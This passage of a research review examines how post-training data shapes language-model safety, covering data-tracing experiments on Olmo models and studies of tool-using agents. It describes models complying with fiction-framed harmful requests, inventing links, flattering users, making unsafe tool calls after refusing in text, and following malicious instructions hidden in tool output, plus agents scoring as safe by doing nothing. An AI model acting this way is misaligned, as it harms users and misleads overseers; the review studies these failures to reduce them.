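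Together, these experiments are the strongest evidence in this area that specific training examples made a released model less safe. They cover only one behaviour in one stage, and Goodfire did not repeat the RL that followed DPO in OLMo 2.

### Forecasting the change before training

Retraining to test every suspicion is slow, and someone has to notice the problem first. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026, tries to forecast what DPO will do before any training. It again compares a model's internal activity on the preferred and rejected responses, this time concept by concept. Training should strengthen the concepts that are more active in the preferred responses.

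The forecasts accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the changes Goodfire measured after training (R² = 0.9). An R² that high can come largely from a few big changes, such as longer answers, so forecasts of small changes in safety may be less accurate.

The case studies trained models of up to 70 billion parameters. Most used Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, but for the largest model, Llama 3 70B, Goodfire used the Tülu 3 preference data. Training on either dataset improved general performance but made models more likely to comply with certain harmful requests, often ones presented as fiction. Goodfire traced this to clusters of pairs in which the preferred response went along with the fiction and the rejected one refused. Changing the data or the training process kept most of the performance gain without the loss of safety. The Allen Institute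 for AI, or Ai2 (2026), which published the data, describes the finding a little more cautiously, saying that Goodfire traced "part of the regression" to such pairs.

Dolci also has a labelled safety portion, so one stage can include both safety data that make the model safer and other pairs that make it less safe.

Forecasting a change was easier than preventing it. After DPO, models gave many more web links in answers about sensitive topics, and nearly all the links were invented. Goodfire's interventions reduced this only partly. Models also began to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics, which an ordinary test missed because overall flattery hardly changed. The interventions did not fully remove this praise either.

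To test the method on a case with a known answer, Goodfire planted mentions of goblins in some responses. A model trained on this data brought up goblins in about half of its answers, including those on unrelated subjects. The method found the planted examples, and the interventions removed the habit. However, a repeated, distinctive word is an easy case, and the failures with links and flattery suggest that the method may not work as well on subtler habits.

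### When filtering fails

Rosser and Lee tried the same general approach on SFT and got a very different result, published on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They started from the Olmo 3 7B checkpoint after midtraining, before any post-training. To keep costs down, they trained a small set of added weights on about 25,000 examples, a 1 percent sample of the Think SFT mix with the same category proportions.

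They chose seven behaviours that became more common during this training:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the positions of the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they scored all 25,000 examples with four kinds of method: a judge model, a probe (a classifier trained on internal activity), a comparison of activity before and after SFT, and a gradient-based method called EK-FAC. They removed the highest-scoring 10 percent in one round and 25 percent in a second, then retrained the model and asked it 100 questions about each behaviour.

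For most behaviours, removing the top examples worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples mentioned both feelings or concerns and the word "valid", yet removing 10 percent of the data did not make the model any less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid. Rosser and Lee also deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the retrained model used bold in just as many answers. One run seemed to remove the references to ethical frameworks, but that model had barely learned to act as an assistant.

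Refusal was the exception. Targeted removal lowered it well below the random baseline, and probes and judge models worked best.

Rosser and Lee had tried the scoring methods on a problem with a known cause, which showed that the methods were not simply broken. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove.

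| How the examples were chosen | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activity before and after SFT | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The judge model found almost all the risky examples, and the behaviour disappeared. EK-FAC removed more of them than the activity-based method did but had much less effect, so the effect depends on more than the number removed. This problem was also far easier than the real one, because half of the data was bad and came from a single source, whereas whatever taught the model to validate feelings may have been thinly spread over the whole mix.

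### Redundancy within a stage

Rosser and Lee's next experiment helps explain the failures. They trained one copy of the same starting checkpoint only on coding problems, and another only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours appeared anyway. For example, the model trained only on coding still presented both sides of political questions. Formatting and the validation of feelings were weaker in these models, and refusal did not increase.

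This is redundancy, meaning that several parts of the data can each produce the behaviour and no particular one is necessary. Redundancy can make a removal experiment badly misleading. Suppose, in an invented example, that the data consist of ten groups, training on any one group makes the model show a behaviour in 50 percent of answers, and each additional group halves the share of answers without it.

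| Groups in the training data (invented) | Answers that show the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 96.9% |
| 9 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

Removing any one group lowers the rate by a tenth of a percentage point, and removing half of the data lowers it by three points. A researcher might conclude that none of the groups matters, even though any one of them could raise the rate from zero to 50 percent.

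One example from preference tuning is *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which studies whether a model can detect that researchers have altered its internal activity. The score is how often the model reports an alteration when there is one, minus how often it does so when there is none. The researchers ran DPO on the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3.1 32B, using 5,000 of the model's preference pairs, and it scored 14.4 points. Leaving out any one domain still gave between 8.3 and 14.2 points, and training on a single domain gave between 3.8 and 14.9. SFT on the preferred responses alone gave a score below zero. The ability clearly came from training on contrasting pairs, but no single domain was necessary for it.

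Refusal is different because models don't learn it from ordinary coding data. Labelled safety examples make up about 4 percent of the Think SFT mix, or roughly 1,000 of Rosser and Lee's 25,000 examples, so removing the top 2,500 could take out nearly all of them. Rosser and Lee also added the top 25 percent of refusal examples to the coding-only data, which restored refusals to a higher level than in the model that had lost the top 10 percent. Much of the refusal behaviour therefore depended on those examples, and adding them could restore it.

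### Narrow behaviours, broad behaviours and earlier stages

Goodfire's success with DPO and Rosser and Lee's failure with SFT might suggest that DPO data are easier to trace than SFT data. One possible reason is that the two responses in a preference pair share a prompt and much of their content, so the difference between them can isolate one choice, such as whether to refuse. An SFT response gives no such contrast and teaches tone, format and subject matter at once. The amount of data removed doesn't explain the different outcomes, since Goodfire removed 8 percent and Rosser and Lee removed 10 to 25 percent.

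Sorting the results by behaviour, however, fits them better than sorting by stage:

| | Narrow behaviour | Broad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Refusal: filtering worked | Presenting both sides, political lean: filtering mostly failed |
| DPO | Compliance with certain harmful requests: filtering removed 63% | Noticing altered internal activity: no domain was necessary |

A narrow behaviour depends on training examples that resemble it, while a broad one can come from almost any example that makes a model act like an assistant. The division isn't perfect, because validating feelings looks narrow but persisted after filtering, as did the flattery about physics to some extent.

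Training data can also be redundant across stages. Olmo 3's midtraining data already include Tülu 3's instruction data, the source of much of the later SFT mix. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of the seven behaviours by the end of midtraining, as part of a general assistant character, and that SFT mainly brought this character out. When they began the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay", a common opening in its own reasoning, every behaviour except refusal moved closer to its post-SFT level, and some reached it.

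To test the idea, they repeated part of the study from an earlier checkpoint that had not gone through midtraining. Filtering worked somewhat better there, especially for validating feelings, so earlier training seems to explain part of the failure. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because filtering still had less effect than they expected. The comparison is also confounded, because the model without midtraining needed four times as much SFT before it acted as an assistant. The low-compute training setup limits the findings too. Their model gave usable assistant answers only 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the released SFT model, and some behaviours might be easier to trace in a fully trained model.

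In the results so far, the remaining SFT data does not fully make up for removed safety data. Removing certain examples lowers refusals in Rosser and Lee's model, and removing the safety datasets lowers Tülu 3's safety score. Whether SFT and later stages can make up for each other's missing safety data remains untested in these models. Olmo 3 uses the same three safety datasets in SFT and DPO, so a test would have to remove them from each stage separately and from both stages in the same run.

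## Evidence from tool-using agents

Almost all the safety scores so far come from conversations, where the failure is harmful text. An agent can also take harmful actions, often while carrying out a reasonable request, and refusal data may not prepare it to avoid them. Experiments on agents are fewer and smaller than those on chat models, and their results conflict on whether safety training survives later training. Much of the conflict seems to come from differences in the starting models and in the definitions of unsafe behavior.

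### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Many of the 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a benchmark with simulated tools, call for care rather than refusal. One asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't state the new dose. The agent should find out the right dose before changing it. Another task reports a fire and asks the agent to send the most suitable firefighting unit. The agent should send the unit while following emergency procedures, and refusing could be one of the least safe responses.

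A model that refuses a harmful request in text may still carry it out through tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that this sometimes happened in every model it covered, though some of the calls may have been exploratory, made before the model decided to refuse. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares chat and tool use in five models with 2,304 prompts. In the worst case, the model made unsafe tool calls for 66 percent of the requests it had refused in chat. The internal signal behind refusals was weaker during tool use in four of the five models. However, restoring it reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four models, so the weaker signal is only part of the explanation.

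Training a model to refuse harmful requests in text sometimes also reduces its tool use on such requests. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot that trained several models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary responses. In three cases, the model made fewer search calls for harmful requests and behaved as before on harmless ones. Llama 3.2 3B also made fewer calls for harmful requests, but its rate of tool use on harmless requests fell to 80.7 percent. The pilot used only one seed.

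Giving a model a tool can make it less safe even if its weights don't change. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested models with and without the ability to search Wikipedia. On StrongREJECT, Qwen2.5 7B's rate of harmful answers rose from 14.3 percent without search to 27.3 percent with it. The 14B version hardly changed. A checkpoint's chat score can therefore be a poor guide to how an agent built from it will behave.

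### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) is the most direct test of whether agents keep their safety training. Plaut used four released models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 14B. Their developers had already given them safety training, so Plaut expected them to start out safe and become less safe when trained to be more helpful, but the models did badly on safety from the start.

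A judge model gave each attempt at a ToolEmu task separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. The four released models averaged about 1.35 for safety and 2.22 for helpfulness. Plaut attributes the low safety scores to a "bias for action". All 19 open-weight models in the project typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information beforehand. On the metformin task, for example, Qwen2.5 7B tried to change the prescription before reading it, then overwrote an existing order with a dose it had guessed.

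Since there was little safe behaviour to erode, Plaut first used DPO to make the models safer. The training data came from 27 models' attempts at all the tasks. Each preference pair contained two attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least two points. One dataset ranked attempts by safety, another by helpfulness and a third by the average of the two. Plaut trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half, and repeated the process with three seeds. Plaut used one judge model's scores for training and another's for testing, so that a model couldn't do well just by learning the first judge's quirks.

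The table averages results over the four models and both judges for the runs with β = 0.05, the setting that allowed larger changes.

| DPO training | Safety (0–3) | Helpfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

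After its safety training, the metformin agent asked the user to confirm the new dose. The second round of training, on helpfulness, undid only a little of this kind of improvement. Plaut measures persistence by comparing three versions of a model:

(safety after both rounds − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

Using the averages in the table, this is (2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48), or about 84 percent. The numerator is the leave-out effect of the whole safety round.

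The main weakness is that the helpfulness training may not have worked. On its own, it left the helpfulness score almost unchanged at 2.21. After safety training, which had lowered helpfulness by 0.73 points, it recovered only 0.14. Most of the added safety may have remained because the helpfulness training changed the model so little. But the safety training used the same method and a similar number of pairs, and it raised safety by a full point, so the settings weren't too weak in general. Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behaviour may overlap, so that a model trained for safety is already close to a local optimum for helpfulness.

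More effective helpfulness training might have reduced safety much more. Across all the runs, safer models were less helpful (R² = 0.77), and an earlier version of the paper estimated a trade-off of 0.83 points of safety for each point of helpfulness. At that rate, restoring helpfulness to 2.22 would have lowered safety to about 1.7, leaving less than a third of the safety gain. This is an extrapolation, and the trade-off might differ under another training method.

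Better combinations of the two scores are possible. GPT-5, which supplied some of the attempts for the training data, scored above 2.2 on both measures with both judges. Training on the average of the two scores didn't reproduce this, perhaps partly because that dataset had only about 2,100 or 3,600 pairs, depending on the judge, while the others had more than 10,000.

ToolEmu also gives a high safety score to an agent that does very little, since it penalises only risky tool calls, and usually not ones that fail. After safety training, Llama's helpfulness score fell from 2.26 to 1.11, so some of its safety improvement may have come from giving up on tasks rather than checking more carefully. Counting how often the agent asked a useful question and how often it just stopped would help separate the two.

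Plaut originally wrote in the paper's title that safety training "persists", but the title of the August 2026 version uses "may persist". The more cautious title fits the evidence better. An earlier version covered three of the four models and reported average persistence of 90 percent with β = 0.05 and 94 percent with β = 0.1. The revision added Mistral NeMo, which had supplied none of the training data, and the average is now 84 percent for both settings. Without Mistral NeMo, the revised scores average about 85 and 91 percent, so the extra model explains only part of the drop.

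### The unknown history of a released model

Researchers who start from a released model don't know how much safety training it has had, or of what kind. Its score before they train it further depends on the developer's entire pipeline, and the developer may not have published the data used. The change in score after the new training shows how that training affected that model, but the same training could affect another model very differently.

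This makes results in either direction hard to interpret. If ordinary training reduces refusals, the cause may be the new data, or the developer's safety training may have been unusually fragile. If 80 written refusals make an agent safer, they may be bringing back behaviour the model learned earlier, and the same 80 might do little for a base model.

Some evidence from chat models supports the idea that safety training can have a lasting effect that later training could revive. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Many of them refused less after training on harmless data. But in every version, a simple classifier fitted to the original model's internal activity could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the models that refused less had not lost the ability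 to recognise harm. It isn't clear that the same applies to careless tool calls, where the request is harmless and the agent has to notice that something is missing.

Plaut's design solves part of the problem. The first round of DPO adds safety training with known data, and the helpfulness-only runs show what happens without it. Plaut did not use the released model as the baseline for persistence because that model's score reflects the original developer's decisions. Every run still started from a released model, though, so the 84 percent applies to Plaut's safety training, not the developer's.

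The effects of a developer's refusal training could therefore fade easily even if those of Plaut's training in careful tool use last. To test both kinds of training on models with a known training history, researchers could start from a base model, train one copy with safety data and one without, and then give both the same agent training. They would still need to check the pretraining data for refusals.

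### When ordinary agent training makes models more harmful

Other experiments found that agents became more harmful after training on harmless tasks. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) used SFT to teach released models to navigate websites and write code, without any harmful examples. They then tested the web agents on harmful tasks with WebDojo, a benchmark they built, and on harmless tasks with WebArena-Lite. Each cell gives the percentage before and after training.

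| Model | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 | 2 → 22 |
| GLM-4 9B | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 | 5 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 | 3 → 7 |

Llama, GLM and Qwen all completed far more harmful tasks after training, but only Llama refused fewer of them. GLM and Qwen had refused almost none before training. They seem to have become more harmful mainly because they got better at using websites, so the rise in their completed tasks isn't good evidence that training eroded their safety.

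Even for Llama, the loss of refusals probably explains only part of the change. Before training, it completed about 35 percent of the harmful tasks it didn't refuse. If it had kept that success rate and only refused less often, it would have completed about 32 percent of all the harmful tasks, up from 24. It actually completed 62 percent. This calculation assumes that the tasks it used to refuse were as hard as the others, but it suggests that greater skill mattered at least as much as fewer refusals.

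The coding results are clearer evidence of erosion. Refusals fell in all three open models and in two closed ones, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini's refusal rate on harmful coding tasks fell from 19.9 to 3.2 percent, while GPT-4o mini's fell from 40.1 to 37.0 percent. Training on harmless code thus had very different effects on two models whose earlier safety training also differed and is largely unpublished.

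RL on harmless search questions has produced mixed results too. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions with a search tool. On harmful requests, the trained models' refusal scores stayed within one point of the original models'. Qwen often turned a harmful request into a safe search, such as one about the legal consequences of a crime. But when Llama searched the web, it still issued harmful queries in 57.1 percent of cases, so its refusal score left out much of its behavior. When Yang and colleagues made models search before they could refuse, the RL-trained models searched much less safely than the originals.

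Zhan and colleagues ran similar training but measured harmful answers instead. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO and with PPO, another RL algorithm.

| Qwen2.5 7B as a search agent | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, RRB | Correct answers, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 27.3% | 29.1% | 45.5% |
| PPO on harmless questions | 36.3% | 32.4% | 54.9% |
| GRPO on harmless questions | 20.0% | 23.0% | 54.7% |

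RRB is a collection of harmful requests from several benchmarks, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge. Both forms of RL improved TriviaQA scores by about the same amount, but PPO made the agent more harmful and GRPO made it less harmful, so an agent can get better at search without becoming more harmful. The GRPO setup had a KL penalty five times as strong, which may have kept the model closer to its earlier behaviour. But that setup also had an extra term to stop the probability of certain words from falling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

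### Why the results differ

The table puts the experiments side by side. All of them started from released models, but Plaut added a round of safety training first.

| Experiment | Later training | What counts as unsafe | Effect of later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut | DPO for helpfulness | Risky tool calls, mostly on ordinary requests | Most of the added safety remained |
| Hahm and colleagues | SFT on web and coding tasks | Completing harmful tasks, or failing to refuse them | More harmful tasks completed, and refusals fell in six of eight comparisons |
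| Yang and colleagues | RL on search questions | Weak refusals, harmful answers and harmful search queries | Refusals unchanged, but some harmful queries |
| Zhan and colleagues | RL on search questions | Harmful answers | Rose with PPO, fell with GRPO |

The training method may explain some of the differences. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compares SFT with RL on automatically checkable tasks in chat models. SFT made the models noticeably more harmful, while RL had no detectable effect on average. These results fit the contrast between Hahm and colleagues' web agents and the stable refusal scores after search RL, but they don't fit the PPO result. GRPO is not reliably safer than PPO, since it reduced the safety of the queries more when Yang and colleagues forced their models to search early.

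The choice of measure matters at least as much. An agent can refuse as often as before and still search for dangerous material, or complete more harmful tasks because it has become more skilled. Plaut's tasks mostly contain no harmful request. An agent could stop refusing criminal requests but still ask before it changes a prescription. The findings of Hahm and Plaut would then both be correct, because they measure different behaviors.

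Running both kinds of test on the same models would settle much of this. A researcher could take Plaut's safety-trained models, apply Hahm and colleagues' web training, then measure careful tool use, refusals of harmful tasks and success on harmless ones. Web training known to improve skills would also address the main weakness of Plaut's experiment.

### Adding safety data to agent training

Safety data made agents much safer in both experiments that added it to task training. Zhan and colleagues mixed 12,204 safety prompts with 79,168 search questions, so safety prompts made up about 13 percent of the mix. In their PPO runs on Qwen2.5 7B, adding the safety prompts cut the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 36.3 to 0.2 percent. The agent trained with safety data answered as many TriviaQA questions correctly as the one trained without it.

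The reward penalised unsafe answers, gave safe answers more credit when they were helpful, and added a small reward or penalty for each search query. Without the query part, harmful answers on RRB rose from 2.2 to 8.9 percent. The effect of the same safety prompts therefore depended on whether the reward also scored the agent's searches.

Part of the improvement came from searching less. The agent trained with safety data searched on 4.9 percent of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 68.6 percent for the agent trained without it. The smaller Qwen2.5 3B improved less and still gave harmful answers to 48.9 percent of the jailbreaks, even though they came from the same collection as its safety training prompts.

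*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) compares several SFT datasets for Qwen3.5-4B. The ordinary set contains 50,000 harmless examples of tool use. The safety examples show an agent refusing a harmful request or ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, while still trying to complete any harmless part of the task. A separate model filtered out examples in which the agent handled the danger badly.

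| SFT data | Harmful tasks refused (AgentHarm) | Attacks that succeeded (AgentSecurityBench) | Harmless tasks completed (AgentDyn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 90.4% | 49.4% |
| Harmless tool use | 27.8% | 85.2% | 25.0% |
| Harmless and unfiltered safety data | 62.5% | 34.7% | 6.1% |
| Harmless and filtered safety data | 75.0% | 23.8% | 6.1% |

The harmless examples barely changed the refusal rate, so nearly all of the rise to 75 percent came from the safety data. The filtered set led to more refusals than the unfiltered one, even though it was smaller (28,705 examples against 32,787). As in the chat experiments, the quality of the examples mattered more than their number.

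The last column shows that completion of harmless AgentDyn tasks, which had already halved after ordinary tool training, fell to 6.1 percent with either safety set. Attacks are less likely to succeed against an agent that can no longer do much. But on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, completion of harmless tasks rose from 36.1 to 42.5 percent when the filtered safety data was added.

*AgentDoG 1.5* also compares SFT alone, RL alone and SFT followed by RL, all from the same released model, and reports that using both stages made the agent safer still. In RL, the reward depended on a task score U and a safety score S. For tasks with a malicious instruction hidden in the environment, it was:

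0.25 × U × S + 0.25 × S + 0.5 × U

If both scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that completes the task safely gets 1. One that completes the task but also obeys the malicious instruction gets 0.5, and one that stays safe but achieves nothing gets 0.25. This scoring discourages the agent from becoming safe by doing nothing, but it also gives a higher reward for completing the task unsafely than for staying safe and failing it.

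The comparison of stages has no RL run that rewards only task success, so its RL result combines the effect of the safety reward with the effect of practice on ordinary tasks. Measuring the leave-out effect would separate the two. Neither this work nor Zhan and colleagues' tested a range of shares of safety data, so it's unclear whether much less safety data would have been enough, or would have reduced performance on ordinary tasks by less.

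### The missing test of an open pipeline

No published study appears to have run agent safety tests on the SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints of a fully open model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* comes closest, auditing all three stages of Olmo 3, but only in chat. Those results may not apply to tool use. DPO made Olmo 3 Instruct less likely to refuse in conversation, but it could have made the model either more or less careful with tools.

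A first test would take fairly little compute because the checkpoints are already public. Each of Plaut's training runs took about 20 GPU-hours, including evaluation on 72 tasks, so evaluating three checkpoints without training should take much less than a typical training experiment. The test would also have to measure success on harmless tasks, since an early checkpoint that can't use tools properly would look safe.

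Researchers could find out which data changed the agent's behaviour by running the same tests on versions of Olmo 3 retrained without its safety datasets. They would need to test the effect of the refusals in the model's tool-use data separately, because those refusals may teach an agent to stop and ask, which is much of what ToolEmu rewards.
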